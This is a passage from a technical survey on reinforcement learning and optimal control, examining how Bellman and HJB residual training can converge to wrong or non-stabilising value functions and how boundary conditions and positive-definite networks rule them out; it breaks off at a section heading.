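In a linear-quadratic problem, researchers can identify the wrong solution because algebra gives all the quadratic solutions. Tassa and Erez used a model of two masses connected by springs, with four state variables. They trained a network with 93 weights on 1,000 points, without discounting, and published three runs. At each iteration, they compared the network with the stabilising solution and the negative definite one on 1,000 new random points. One run converged to the stabilising solution, another to the negative definite one, and the third to neither. Gradually raising the discount time constant during training always led to the stabilising solution, though Tassa and Erez do not state how many runs they tried.

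They describe the Riccati equation as having two solutions, one positive definite and one negative definite. But a controllable system with four state variables has 4, 8 or 16 real symmetric solutions if the eigenvalues of the Hamiltonian matrix are distinct. The third run may therefore have ended near a solution that stabilises some directions and not others. It may also have approached a solution that isn't quadratic, or stalled. The published comparison covers only two solutions, so it can't distinguish these cases.

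Tassa and Erez also attribute the extra solution to a shortcut in the algorithm, which finds the greedy input by setting a derivative to zero. In principle, this could give a maximum instead of a minimum. That can't happen in a linear-quadratic problem, because the cost of effort, uᵀRu, curves upwards in every direction. The point where the derivative is zero is always the minimum, and the negative definite solution satisfies the HJB equation exactly as written, so the shortcut can't be the cause there.

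The starting point is a better explanation for the mixed results. For dx/dt = ax + u, residual descent reaches the stabilising solution only if it starts above p = a, and Levenberg–Marquardt steps cannot cross that dividing point either, whatever their damping. Without control, the masses and springs conserve energy, so their motion neither grows nor dies out, which corresponds to a = 0. A network that starts near zero therefore starts near the dividing point, so small differences in its initial weights could decide which solution it reaches. This argument is an analogy with the one-dimensional case and does not prove the result in four dimensions.

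You and colleagues trained a network with layers of 128 units on their two-dimensional example with identity matrices, which is unstable without control. They used 10,000 states from the square [−2, 2]². After 1,000 epochs with the Adam optimiser, the error was below 10⁻⁴, but the network had learned the undesired solution −0.414(x₁² + x₂²), up to a constant, and trajectories under its greedy policy diverged.

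That error is small enough to show that the network trained by You and colleagues had solved the equation rather than stopped partway. For functions of the form p(x₁² + x₂²), the squared residual averaged over the training square is about 10 when p = 0. It falls below 10⁻⁴ only when p is within about 0.001 of either 2.414 or −0.414, and these two ranges are equally wide. A lower error would have shown that the network was closer to a solution, but not which one.

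The solution their network found depended on the initialisation, and under two common schemes it tended to be the negative definite one. This does not fit their argument from the number of solutions. By that argument, training should usually end at one of the mixed solutions on the ring, because they make up all but two of the quadratic solutions in this example, but the runs they describe ended at the extremes.

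A calculation that You and colleagues do not make accounts for this, at least for quadratic functions V(x) = xᵀPx. Let M = P − I. The residual is then δ(x) = xᵀ(2I − M²)x, and residual descent changes M at the rate

dM/ds = GM + MG,

where s measures training time and G is the average of δ(x)xxᵀ over the training states. A matrix that follows this rule always has the form M = ΦM₀Φᵀ, where M₀ is its starting value and Φ is invertible. By Sylvester's law of inertia, the number of positive eigenvalues of such a matrix never changes. The number of eigenvalues of P above 1 is therefore the same throughout training, as long as the steps are small:

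| Eigenvalues of P above 1 at the start | Solution that training can reach | State under the greedy policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.414 in every direction | returns to the target |
| 1 | a mixed solution on the ring | diverges from almost every start |
| 0 | −0.414 in every direction | diverges |

If a newly initialised network is nearly flat around the target, both eigenvalues are close to zero. Residual descent then leads to the negative definite solution, however many mixed solutions there are. It would reach the stabilising solution only if the initial function had a second derivative above 2 in every direction. A network is not restricted to quadratic functions, so this is a prediction to test and not a full account of the experiment. Training the same network from many starts with different initial curvatures, and counting how often it reaches each solution, would test the prediction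 with little compute. Neither Tassa and Erez nor You and colleagues report how often each solution appears over many random starts.

### Cart-pole, drone and pendulum

The evidence from nonlinear systems is closer to practice but harder to interpret, because nobody has listed all the solutions. Tassa and Erez trained a controller to swing up a 1 m, 0.1 kg pole on a 1 kg cart. They used 10,000 points in the four-dimensional state space, 500 more at its exits, and a network with 1,049 weights. They combined their two aids by first raising the discount time constant while the smoothing term stayed large, then reducing the smoothing term. A typical run took 250 iterations and about four hours.

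Starting with the pole hanging still, the controller rocked the cart to build up energy, then raised the pole and balanced it after almost 30 seconds. It succeeded even though the discount time constant was only 1.5 seconds, which gives a reward 30 seconds away a weight of about two billionths. But Tassa and Erez published no cart-pole run without the two aids, so their result shows that residual descent can succeed on this task, but not that it would have found a wrong solution without them.

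You et al. compared plain networks with positive-definite networks, which are zero at the target and positive everywhere else by construction. They trained both kinds on a cart-pole and on a planar drone, which flies in a vertical plane, using five random seeds for each kind on each system. Both kinds reached a low TD residual, but only the positive-definite networks produced controllers that stabilised the system.

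They also compared the positive-definite network with an earlier method by Lutter and colleagues (2020), which minimises the HJB residual while gradually weakening the discount. The table gives the final costs, where lower is better:

| System | Positive-definite network | Lutter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.87 | 4.38 |
| Cart-pole | 6.98 | 10.28 |
| Planar drone | 8.64 | 362.31 |

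The gap is about fivefold for the linear system, 1.5-fold for the cart-pole and 42-fold for the drone. These figures compare two ways of avoiding undesired solutions. They do not measure the harm such solutions do, and a high cost can also come from a controller that is merely inaccurate.

The comparison between plain and positive-definite networks is more informative because both used the same equation and systems. It is good evidence that a low residual does not guarantee a working controller outside linear-quadratic problems. It does not establish that the plain networks found another exact solution, because You et al. did not identify the functions these networks learned, and an average residual can be low even when the equation fails badly in a small but important region.

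Smooth networks allow a partial test. If the learned function has zero slope at the target, half its matrix of second derivatives there should be close to a solution of the Riccati equation for the linearised system. For a cart-pole, which has four state variables, this equation has at most 16 real symmetric solutions when the eigenvalues are distinct, only one of which stabilises the system. A match with any of the others would suggest an undesired solution, and a poor match with all of the solutions would suggest an approximation error.

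Fotiadis and Vamvoudakis (2025), in *A Physics-Informed Learning Framework to Solve the Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control Problem*, trained a network with three layers of 100 units to control a damped pendulum around its hanging position. They first replaced the infinite-horizon problem with one that stops after T seconds, because the finite-horizon HJB equation has a unique solution. When they then trained the same kind of network directly on the infinite-horizon equation, the resulting value function was poor and seemingly discontinuous. They suggest this could be because the infinite-horizon equation has multiple solutions.

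They measured how well each learned function satisfied the infinite-horizon equation:

| Training problem | Mean squared residual |
|---|---|
| Horizon of 1 second | 0.0453 |
| Horizon of 2 seconds | 0.0041 |
| Horizon of 3 seconds | 0.0026 |
| Horizon of 4 seconds | 0.0022 |
| Infinite horizon, trained directly | 0.0122 |

Direct training left a residual more than five times as large as the four-second problem did. If the network had settled on a wrong but exact solution, the residual should have been smaller. Fotiadis and Vamvoudakis also raise the possibility that training on the infinite-horizon equation can stall, and this explanation fits the numbers at least as well.

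This system also supports the multiple-solutions explanation less than the systems above do. The hanging pendulum returns to its target without any control, so in the one-dimensional analogy a network that starts near zero is on the correct side of the dividing point. With the published masses and lengths, the linearised pendulum's Hamiltonian matrix has eigenvalues 2.7 ± 2.2i and −2.7 ± 2.2i. These form a single complex group, so the Riccati equation has only two real symmetric solutions near the target, one of them stabilising. Solutions with kinks remain possible.

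Even so, the table shows that choosing a network by its residual can select the worse policy. The network trained with a one-second horizon had the largest residual, yet Fotiadis and Vamvoudakis judged its value function and policy reasonable in direction. The directly trained network had about a quarter of that residual and a worse policy. They based these judgements on plots of the learned functions, so it is unknown how much the control performance differed.

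### How often training finds a wrong solution

*Low Residuals, Wrong Value* (Jimenez, Tejerina-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which a pursuer moving at speed 1.2 chases an evader moving at speed 1. The value is the time until capture, capped at 8. The pursuer tries to shorten this time and the evader tries to extend it, so the equation contains both a maximum and a minimum and is called the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. The experiment used ten random starts per set-up, which is enough for a first estimate of how often undesired solutions occur.

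The players move on a circle or on its two- or four-dimensional counterpart, a torus, where anyone who leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite one. On these spaces Jimenez and colleagues know the value function exactly. If d is the shortest distance between the players and τ the time left to play, it is

V⋆ = min(τ, (d − 0.08)/0.2),

because the gap closes at speed 0.2 and capture happens at a distance of 0.08. They trained four kinds of network on each of the three spaces with ten seeds each, 120 runs in total. The kinds differed in how they received the players' relative position:

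- The Fourier-feature network received sines and cosines of the position, which made its output periodic and smooth. It reached a wrong solution in all 30 runs.
- The soft-periodic network received the position itself, and an extra loss term penalised mismatches between opposite sides. It found the value function in one and two dimensions but became unreliable in four.
- The min-of-charts network calculated a value for each route around the torus and kept the smallest. It succeeded in 27 of 30 runs.
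- The geometric network also received the shortest distance d. It succeeded in all 30 runs.

The wrong functions were zigzags like those in the example with two exits. Their slope was right almost everywhere, but they had valleys where the value function has none, as if the evader could also be caught there. They can only underestimate the time to capture. The undesired quadratic solutions in linear-quadratic control are also too low, since none is ever larger than the stabilising solution.

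The medians over ten seeds show how weakly the loss reflects the error in value:

| Network and space | Validation loss | Typical error in V | States within 5% of V⋆ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier-feature, circle | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.36 | 44% |
| Fourier-feature, two dimensions | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.38 | 33% |
| Fourier-feature, four dimensions | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.61 | 16% |
| Soft-periodic, two dimensions | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.020 | 100% |
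| Soft-periodic, four dimensions | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.51 | 69% |
| Geometric, four dimensions | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.009 | 100% |

The typical error is a root mean square. An error of 1.36 is large on the circle, where capture never takes longer than 4.6. As the number of dimensions rose from one to four, the Fourier-feature network's loss fell by more than two thirds while its error nearly doubled. In four dimensions this network was wrong at most states, yet its loss was slightly lower than that of the soft-periodic network in two dimensions, which was correct. No fixed threshold on the loss could therefore accept the correct network and reject the wrong one.

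It works better to compare networks on the same space, where the median loss of the geometric network was about 70 to 150 times lower than that of the Fourier-feature network. An engineer who had trained both would have had reason to distrust the Fourier-feature network. With only that network, the engineer would have seen a small loss that was still falling when training ended.

These frequencies don't carry over to linear-quadratic control, where the false solution −0.414x² is smooth and has zero residual. The false solutions in the game have kinks, and the game also has a time limit and fixed values at its end, which rule out solutions with a growing leftover term. The failure rate's strong dependence on the network does carry over. On the same equation, with the same optimiser and number of training steps, the rate was 100 percent for one architecture and zero for another.

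A simpler problem, a one-dimensional eikonal equation, gave a failure rate in between. Jimenez and colleagues cite an experiment by Golpashin and colleagues in which a network ended at a wrong solution to this equation on about half of ten seeds. The equation prescribes the size of the slope at every point, as |V′| = 1 does in the example with two exits.

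## Other ways a small Bellman error can hide a wrong value function

A network can have a small residual and a wrong value function even when the Bellman equation has only one solution. The data may lack important transitions, the function class may be too small to contain the solution, or the network may have so many weights that the data do not determine them. All of these can look like convergence to an undesired solution, but they need different remedies. For example, more data can supply the missing transitions but cannot rule out −0.414x², which satisfies its Bellman equation at every state.

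### Errors that cancel

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) examines how well the Bellman error predicts the error in a value function. The Bellman error is the TD residual with its sign reversed and any randomness averaged out. The paper considers a fixed policy and a discount factor below one, so the full Bellman equation has exactly one solution.

Let z be a state together with an action, and let Δ(z) be the amount by which the learned function is too high there. The true function satisfies the equation, so only the errors remain:

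Bellman error at z = Δ(z) − γ E Δ(z⁺).

Errors with the same sign largely cancel in the Bellman error. With γ = 0.99, a function that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1. A function that is wrong by 1, with a random sign at each z, also has an average absolute Bellman error of 1.

They prove that if the absolute Bellman error averages C over the states and actions that the policy visits, the average absolute value error can be anywhere from C/(1 + γ) to C/(1 − γ). For C = 1 and γ = 0.99, the range is about 0.5 to 100.

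A constant error in the value function leaves the greedy policy unchanged, but an error that varies can change the policy and still cancel completely in the Bellman error. If the value error Δ grows by a factor of 1/γ at every step, the Bellman error is exactly zero. This Δ is another form of the leftover term in an undesired solution. In a finite problem, Δ cannot keep growing, so the Bellman error must be nonzero somewhere, but the data may not cover it.

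### Limited data

The smallest example has two states and no rewards, so the true values are zero. The dataset contains a single transition, from s₀ to s₁. The learned function then only has to satisfy Q(s₀) = γQ(s₁). With γ = 0.99, Q(s₀) = 99 and Q(s₁) = 100 satisfy this exactly, and so do 990 and 1,000. Adding a transition from s₁ to either state would make zero the only solution.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that whenever the policy can lead from the dataset to a state-action pair missing from it, infinitely many wrong value functions have zero Bellman error on the whole dataset.

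They tested the effect on five simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The task was to predict the rewards of an expert policy from data that a noisier version of this policy had collected. They compared residual descent with fitted Q-evaluation, which repeatedly fits a network to targets from a frozen earlier copy and so resembles the semi-gradient update. The table gives the mean squared Bellman error and the value error as a share of the average true value:

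| Robot and noise level | Residual descent: Bellman error | Value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, none | 0.96 | 3% | 38.96 | 3% |
| HalfCheetah, 0.5 | 0.09 | 50% | 144.04 | 25% |
| Humanoid, none | 1.11 | 6% | 45.58 | 2% |
| Humanoid, 0.5 | 0.07 | 63% | 483.69 | 10% |

For residual descent, the noisiest data made the Bellman error more than ten times smaller and the value error more than ten times larger. On all 25 noisy datasets, fitted Q-evaluation had a larger Bellman error but a smaller value error than residual descent. These results are from 2022, so the error sizes may differ for newer networks and training methods, but the proposition about missing transitions does not depend on the network. Without noise, however, the Bellman error correlated strongly with the value error among functions trained by the same algorithm.

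Testing on held-out data does not expose this failure if the same transitions are missing from that data too. Fujimoto and colleagues measured both the Bellman error and the value error on separate test data, but they had collected it with the same noisy policy. A better check is to run the policy under evaluation and measure the Bellman error along its path. The value error at the start is the average Bellman error along that path, with later steps discounted, divided by 1 − γ. A jump in the Bellman error at unfamiliar states suggests missing data, and training on those states should then correct the value function.

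### When the function class is too small

Suppose the candidate function is a weighted sum of fixed features, Q(z) = θᵀψ(z). The right-hand side of the Bellman equation is usually not such a sum, so no choice of weights satisfies the equation everywhere. If the semi-gradient update settles, it does so where its average step is zero:

E[ ψ(z) ( c(z) + γ minᵤ Q(x⁺, u) − Q(z) ) ] = 0.

This is the projected Bellman equation. It requires only that the residual, weighted by each feature, average to zero over the training data, so the residual can be nonzero at individual z. Because the average depends on the data, the same problem can have different solutions with different data.

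Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, show that even with a single weight the equation can have one solution, two or none. A reader can check this with one state and two actions, an example that is not theirs. Each action costs 1 and leads back to the same state, and γ = 0.9, so both true values are 10. Let the features of the actions be 1 and 2, and let the data contain both equally often. The average step is 1.5 − 1.15θ for positive θ and 1.5 + 0.2θ for negative θ, so it is zero at θ = 1.30 and at θ = −7.5. If each action earned 1 instead, the 1.5 would become −1.5 and there would be no solution. (Mehta and Meyn's proposition states the sign conditions for two solutions and for none the wrong way round.)

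At θ = −7.5, the residuals of the two actions are −5 and 2.5, which cancel when weighted by the features 1 and 2. The sign of this failure is that the weights have stopped moving on average, but residuals at individual states and actions are large and have opposite signs. A richer function class would reduce these residuals. With a separate weight for each action, this example has only the correct solution.

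### Two solutions although the true function fits

A small Bellman error can hide a wrong value function even when the function class contains the true Q-function. Mehta and Meyn construct an example with two states, two actions and γ = 0.75. One of their two features is the true Q-function, so the weights (1, 0) are correct. The other is the Q-function of a second problem with the same transitions but different costs, and the weights (0, 1) select it.

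| State, action | Chance that the next state is 0 | Cost | True Q | Other feature | Residual of the other feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.2164 | 3.33 | 4.94 | 6.56 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.6077 | 1.03 | 2.92 | 8.57 | −3.47 |
| 1, 0 | 0.8437 | 2.34 | 4.41 | 5.41 | 1.51 |
| 1, 1 | 0.3130 | 0.24 | 1.92 | 3.68 | 0 |

The last column is calculated from their matrices. They print 3.5603 where the table has 6.56, but their other numbers require 6.5603. For action 1 in state 0, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is 1.03 + 0.75 × (0.6077 × 6.56 + 0.3923 × 3.68) = 5.10. The function gives 8.57, so the residual is −3.47.

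The greedy policy for the other feature takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1. The residual is zero for exactly these two choices. If the training data come from this policy, they contain no sign of an error, and (0, 1) solves the projected equation. The function also predicts this policy's cost correctly, but that cost is 6.56 from state 0, compared with 2.92 for the optimal policy, which always takes action 1.

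Mehta and Meyn trained with a nearly greedy policy that made one choice in a thousand at random. This moved the wrong solution only slightly, to the weights (0.008, 0.994). They chose a starting point from which about half of 500 Q-learning runs ended near each solution. Residual descent also had two resting points. When all actions were random, only the correct solution remained for both algorithms. Judging by the residuals in the table, this is probably because random actions also sample the two choices where the wrong function fails.

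Random data do not always prevent this problem, since the one-state example has two solutions even when the actions are evenly mixed. Mehta and Meyn suggest training several times and keeping the weights whose policy has the lowest measured cost. This selects by performance, so it can also reject undesired solutions of the exact equation if at least one run finds a better solution.

### Convergence to the worst policy

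Training can also end at the worst available policy from every starting point. Young and Sutton (2020) give a five-state example in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*. From state A, the left path goes through B and D and earns 1 and then −1, for a total of 0. The right path goes through C and E and earns −1 and then 3, for a total of 2. The value function must assign one shared value to B and E and another to C and D.

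1. Suppose the policy goes right. The correct values on that path are 2 for C and 3 for E.
2. Because of the shared values, B also gets 3. It now looks better than C, so the greedy policy switches to the left.
3. The correct values on the left path are 0 for B and −1 for D. C therefore also gets −1, and the policy stays on the left.

Each fit is exact on the states that the policy visits, yet training always ends with a total reward of 0 instead of 2. After training, the residual is zero at every state except E. It is zero even at C, because C's value of −1 equals its reward of −1 plus E's value of 0. An engineer who tried only one step of the right path would therefore find no error, and would have to follow the path to the end to detect it.

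Young and Sutton ran Q-learning and two actor-critic methods (which train a separate policy alongside the value function) 30 times each, and all three consistently converged to the worse policy. Young and Sutton also trained small neural networks on a version of the problem without explicitly shared values. With two hidden units, 23 of 30 runs usually settled on the worse policy's values, and the other seven kept switching between policies. Networks with four hidden units learned the better policy, though slowly. The failure also occurs when the algorithm fits total rewards directly instead of using the Bellman equation, so extra Bellman solutions cannot be its cause.

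### Too many parameters

A network with more weights than the data can determine can represent many functions that satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on the dataset. Which one training finds depends on the update rule and the initial weights.

If the data contain only one transition, from s to s⁺ with a cost of 1 and γ = 0.9, zero residual requires only that V(s) = 1 + 0.9V(s⁺). When the network has a separate weight for each state and both values start at zero, the semi-gradient update changes only V(s) and ends at V(s) = 1 and V(s⁺) = 0, while residual descent changes both values and ends at V(s) = 0.55 and V(s⁺) = −0.50. Both solutions have zero residual. If s⁺ is the target, the semi-gradient solution is correct. If a further cost of 5 follows s⁺, the true values are V(s) = 5.5 and V(s⁺) = 5, and both solutions are wrong.

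*Understanding and Leveraging Overparameterization in Recursive Value Estimation* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result for linear functions and a fixed policy. When the weights start at zero, residual descent finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that satisfy the equation on the data. The semi-gradient update, when it converges, finds the smallest such weights that are also combinations of the features of the states where the recorded transitions begin. In the example, the features of s⁺ are not among these, so its value stays at zero.

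They used this result to design two penalties for deep networks. One discourages last-layer weights outside the space of those features, and the other keeps the features close to perpendicular. On fixed data from random policies, the penalties closed the performance gap between residual descent and the semi-gradient update on two of four control tasks, Acrobot and Reacher. On Cart Pole, residual descent did better than the semi-gradient update when neither used penalties, so neither update always leads to the better function.

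To detect this failure, an engineer can train twice on the same data with different initial weights or update rules. If both runs reach a small residual but their predictions clearly differ, the training conditions do not determine the function. Undesired solutions of the exact equation give the same result. To tell the two causes apart, the engineer can add transitions where the predictions differ most. The disagreement should shrink if there was too little data, but it can persist if the equation has several solutions.

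### Do multiple solutions explain sensitivity to seeds?

Deep reinforcement learning often gives different results when only the random seed or a hyperparameter (a setting the engineer chooses, such as the learning rate) changes. You et al. suggest that multiple Bellman solutions "may partly explain" this sensitivity in value-based methods. Their direct evidence is the two-dimensional linear example, in which different initialisation schemes led to different solutions. For the sensitivity itself, they cite *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo et al., 2024).

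That study, by Obando-Ceron and colleagues, instead tested whether the best hyperparameter setting in one situation is also the best in another. They varied 12 hyperparameters of two agents on 26 Atari games, in about 108,000 training runs. For each hyperparameter, they ranked its values by final performance and calculated a score from how far each value's rank moved between situations. If three batch sizes rank 1, 2, 3 in one game and 3, 2, 1 in another, the score is 0.67. A score of 0 means that the ranking never changes.

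Good settings mostly carried over from one agent to the other, but mostly not from short to long training or from one game to another. The five seeds per setting were used to estimate averages and their spread, so the score does not measure sensitivity to seeds. Obando-Ceron and colleagues suspect that changes in the data and targets during training cause much of the inconsistency. They did not examine which Bellman solution any run had reached, so their results neither support nor rule out the explanation given by You and colleagues.

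The design of the benchmarks says more. Standard tasks have several features that linear-quadratic control lacks, and not all of them remove the extra exact solutions:

| Feature | Effect on the solutions of the exact equation |
|---|---|
| Discounting alone | Does not ensure a single solution; linear-quadratic problems keep their undesired ones |
| Discounting with bounded rewards | Leaves one bounded solution, and only one in total if there are finitely many states |
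| Terminal states | Leave one solution if every policy must end within a fixed number of steps and training uses the correct final values |
| Semi-gradient updates | Do not change the solutions, only which of them training can reach |

An Atari game runs in fixed memory, so it has finitely many states, and the agents discount future rewards. The exact equation over these states therefore has only one solution, so the mechanism that produces −0.414x² cannot explain sensitivity on these games. The other failures remain possible because the agents see only screen images, learn from limited data that their own policies collect, and use function approximation. The suggestion is more plausible for continuous control with unbounded costs, especially when training uses residual descent.

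Random seeds can also affect the result when training doesn't involve solving the Bellman equation. In *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?*, Wissmann, Hein and colleagues trained small networks to balance a cart-pole. With ordinary Q-learning targets, 3.8 percent of the training iterations produced a successful policy. When they calculated the targets by simulating the policy with the true dynamics, the share rose to 28 percent, but bad policies still often followed good ones.

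Wissmann and colleagues then saved the targets from each iteration and fitted new networks to them with 100 different seeds. The resulting policies still varied widely in performance, and neither training error nor validation error predicted which would be good. They attribute this to jumps in the true Q-function, which a network smooths over in ways that can change the preferred action. Because the targets were fixed, the spread within an iteration cannot come from multiple Bellman solutions. The improvement from 3.8 to 28 percent shows that the way Q-learning computes its targets contributes to the instability, but not whether multiple solutions play a part.

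## Ruling out undesired solutions with boundary conditions and positive-definite networks

More data cannot rule out an undesired solution that satisfies the Bellman equation at every state, so an engineer has to add a requirement. One option is a boundary condition, which fixes V at certain states. Another is to fix the sign of V everywhere except at the target.

### What a boundary condition fixes

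If V solves the Bellman equation, its value at a state equals the cost of its greedy policy up to some time plus the value of V at the state reached by then. A boundary condition fixes this last term at a known value for trajectories that end on the boundary, but not for those that end elsewhere.

An example from You and colleagues shows why this matters. In their two-dimensional problem with identity matrices, the stabilising solution equals 1 + √2 on the unit circle. Suppose the engineer requires V = 1 + √2 there. The function

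V(x) = (1 − √2)(x₁² + x₂²) + 2√2

also meets this condition and satisfies the HJB equation. It is the negative definite solution plus a constant, so its greedy policy makes the state diverge.

The leftover term explains the failure. The greedy policy pushes a state inside the circle out to the circle, where V is correct. A policy that instead brings the state to the target ends with a leftover term of 2√2, or about 2.83, although the true remaining cost there is zero. This makes the better policy's estimated cost too high.

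Requiring V(0) = 0 as well excludes this function. Together, the two conditions leave only one solution inside the circle, 2.414(x₁² + x₂²). At distance r from the target, the HJB equation limits the outward slope of V to 4.83r, so V can rise by at most 2.414 between the target and the circle. The two conditions require exactly this rise along every radius, and only this solution provides it. V(0) = 0 would not be enough by itself, since every quadratic solution satisfies it. But the engineer has to know the correct value on the circle, which is part of what training should find.

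A wrong guess for a boundary value can leave the equation with no solution. You et al. keep the condition on the unit circle and add V = 0 on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 0.5. By the same slope limit, V can rise by at most 1.207 between the two circles, but the conditions require a rise of 2.414. A network trained on both conditions can reduce one error only by increasing another.

Boundary values are easier to obtain when the task ends at the boundary. In *Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs*, Cohen, Hebner and colleagues (2026) consider noisy systems that stop when the state leaves a bounded region, incurring a known exit cost. Under mild conditions, a smooth function that satisfies the HJB equation and equals the exit cost on the boundary is the value function. If the noise acts in every direction, it eventually carries the state out of the region, so trajectories end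 where V is known.

Their network meets the boundary condition whatever its weights, so the loss needs no separate term for it. The network solved problems with up to 200 state variables. However, an algorithm may fail to find a solution even when it is unique. Training could end at a non-optimal policy in an example where the minimisation over inputs lacked a convexity-like property.

### Conditions at the edge of the training region

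Stabilisation tasks usually have no natural exit, but training still covers only a bounded region. Tassa and Erez sorted the points on its edge by what trajectories can do there. The table applies their rules to the edge x = 2 of a one-dimensional region:

| System | Range of the input u | Speed at x = 2 | Trajectories | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = −x + u | −1 to 1 | −3 to −1 | always enter | Use the HJB equation as usual |
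| dx/dt = x + u | −1 to 1 | 1 to 3 | always leave | Set V to a given exit cost |
| dx/dt = x + u | −3 to 3 | −1 to 5 | may do either | Remove the outward part of the motion |

At edge points where trajectories always leave the region, the HJB equation does not hold because the future cost is undefined beyond the edge. Tassa and Erez therefore replaced the residual at these points with the difference between V and the exit cost. They had the most trouble with points where trajectories may or may not leave, and advised choosing the region to avoid such points where possible. Where they could not avoid them, they discarded the outward component of the velocity and kept the component along the edge, an idea they credit to Rémi Munos. In the car-on-the-hill task, this meant capping the car's speed at 4 m/s.

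This change, like a ban on leaving the region, makes the undesired solution −0.414x² of the one-dimensional problem violate the HJB equation at the edge. At x = 2, its residual is 4 instead of zero, which is the cost of staying at the edge with no input.

But the condition constrains the function only at the edge. For example, a function can equal −0.414x² up to |x| = 1.9 and 2.414x² − 10.21 beyond. It has zero residual at the edge and satisfies the HJB equation everywhere except at two valleys, where its greedy policy leaves the state stuck. A smooth network could round off these valleys while adding little residual. The false bump that Tassa and Erez found in the car-on-the-hill task also appeared even though they had imposed all their edge conditions.

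Lutter, Belousov and colleagues (2019), in *HJB Optimal Feedback Control with Deep Differential Value Functions and Action Constraints*, tried requiring that the state never leave the region under the greedy policy, which needs no exit cost. For V = px², the speed at x = 2 is 2(1 − p), so p must be at least 1, which rules out −0.414 but not 2.414. They added the square of any outward speed to the loss and showed that a large enough weight on this penalty removes the minimum at the undesired solution.

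Gradient descent can still fail after that minimum is removed. The squared residual and the squared penalty both have zero gradient at p = 1, so gradient descent with small steps that starts below 1 approaches p = 1 and stalls there, with a residual of 2x². Penalising the outward speed instead of its square would avoid this, because the penalty would still push p upwards as p approached 1.

Lutter and colleagues gave up the condition for other reasons. Even for a mass on a line, a simple box of positions and velocities does not work, because a mass moving right at the right-hand edge leaves the box whatever force acts on it. The region must exclude states from which the controller can't stop in time, and its shape depends on the cost. A level set of the value function would work, since optimal trajectories cross it inwards, but finding one requires knowing the value function. They also objected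 that the condition acts only locally, so a network may still approach another solution inside the region. *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies* (2021) repeats both objections.

### Why a positive solution is stabilising

A requirement on the sign of V applies at every state, not only at the boundary. You et al. prove that requiring V to be zero at the target and positive everywhere else is enough for stability when there is no discounting. The proof assumes that V is smooth and satisfies the HJB equation, and that the running cost is positive except when the system rests at the target.

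1. The greedy input π(x) attains the minimum in the HJB equation, so c(x, π(x)) + (∂V/∂x) f(x, π(x)) = 0. The last term is the rate at which V changes along the trajectory, which gives dV/dt = −c(x, π(x)). V falls at exactly the rate at which cost accumulates.
2. Draw a small sphere around the target, and let m be the smallest value of V on it. This is positive. A trajectory that starts inside the sphere with V below m can never cross it, because V would have to rise. Starts close enough to the target therefore stay close.
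3. Suppose a trajectory stayed in a bounded region but never came within some distance ρ of the target. The running cost would then stay above some positive number d, and V would fall below zero after a time of at most V(x₀)/d. This is impossible, so the state comes arbitrarily close to the target and, by the second step, stays there.

A function V that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and never rises along trajectories is called a Lyapunov function. It plays the role of energy in a pendulum with friction. Standard versions of Lyapunov's theorem that guarantee every starting state leads to the target also require V to grow without limit far away, which keeps the state from escaping to infinity. You et al. omit this condition from their theorem, but their network meets it.

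For dx/dt = x + u, both roots satisfy the first step, but only one is positive:

| V(x) | Running cost under the greedy policy | dV/dt | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.414x² | 6.83x² | −6.83x² | returns to the target |
| −0.414x² | 1.17x² | −1.17x² | diverges |

In the second row, V starts below zero and can keep falling forever.

The same test excludes the non-quadratic solutions that counting eigenvectors does not reveal. For example, the function x₁² + x₂² + √2·√((x₁² − x₂² − 9)² + 4x₁²x₂²) is positive throughout the training square, but it equals 12.73 at the target. Subtracting 12.73 makes it zero there but −0.41 at the point (1, 0).

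Positivity also makes V the lowest cost among policies that bring the state to the target, because the leftover term vanishes under all of them. Therefore, only one function can meet the conditions. Other work extends this uniqueness to wider classes of problems. Motta and Sartori (2013), in *The value function of an asymptotic exit-time optimal control problem*, prove uniqueness for nonnegative solutions when trajectories approach the target without reaching it, as in linear-quadratic control. *An Optimal Control Approach to Finite-Time Stabilization of Linear Systems* (2026) states it for smooth positive definite functions in a problem whose costs need not be quadratic, but leaves part of the proof to a later paper.

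*Bounded-From-Below Solutions of the Hamilton-Jacobi Equation for Optimal Control Problems* (Malisoff, 2002) rules out undesired solutions by requiring only that V have a lower bound and equal 0 on the target, when trajectories that run off to infinity have infinite cost. On the whole line, this excludes −0.414x², which has no lower bound. The lower-bound condition doesn't help when a network is trained on a bounded region, because every continuous function has a lower bound there.

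Malisoff also shows why the running cost must be positive away from the target. In one example, a point moves along a line at a speed of at most 1. The target is 0, but the running cost is also zero at ±1 and ±2. At least two functions then satisfy the HJB equation and are zero at the target. The first is the true value function, which is the lowest cost of reaching 0. The second is the lowest cost of reaching any one of the points 0, 2 and −2. At x = 2, the first is 7.39 and the second is 0.

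Requiring V to be positive excludes the second function, but it doesn't exclude every undesired solution. Adding a penalty of 3 for stopping at ±2 gives a function that is positive everywhere except at 0. This function still satisfies the equation in the viscosity sense, and its greedy policy still moves a point that starts near 2 to 2 and keeps it there.

Discounting breaks the first step of the proof, because dV/dt becomes V/τ − c. In the one-dimensional problem with τ = 0.25, the value function 0.414x² is positive, but V/τ is 1.66x² and the running cost is only 1.17x², so dV/dt is also positive. V rises along trajectories because the optimal policy itself lets the state diverge. You et al. acknowledge that their theorem may fail under strong discounting.

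### A network that is positive whatever its weights

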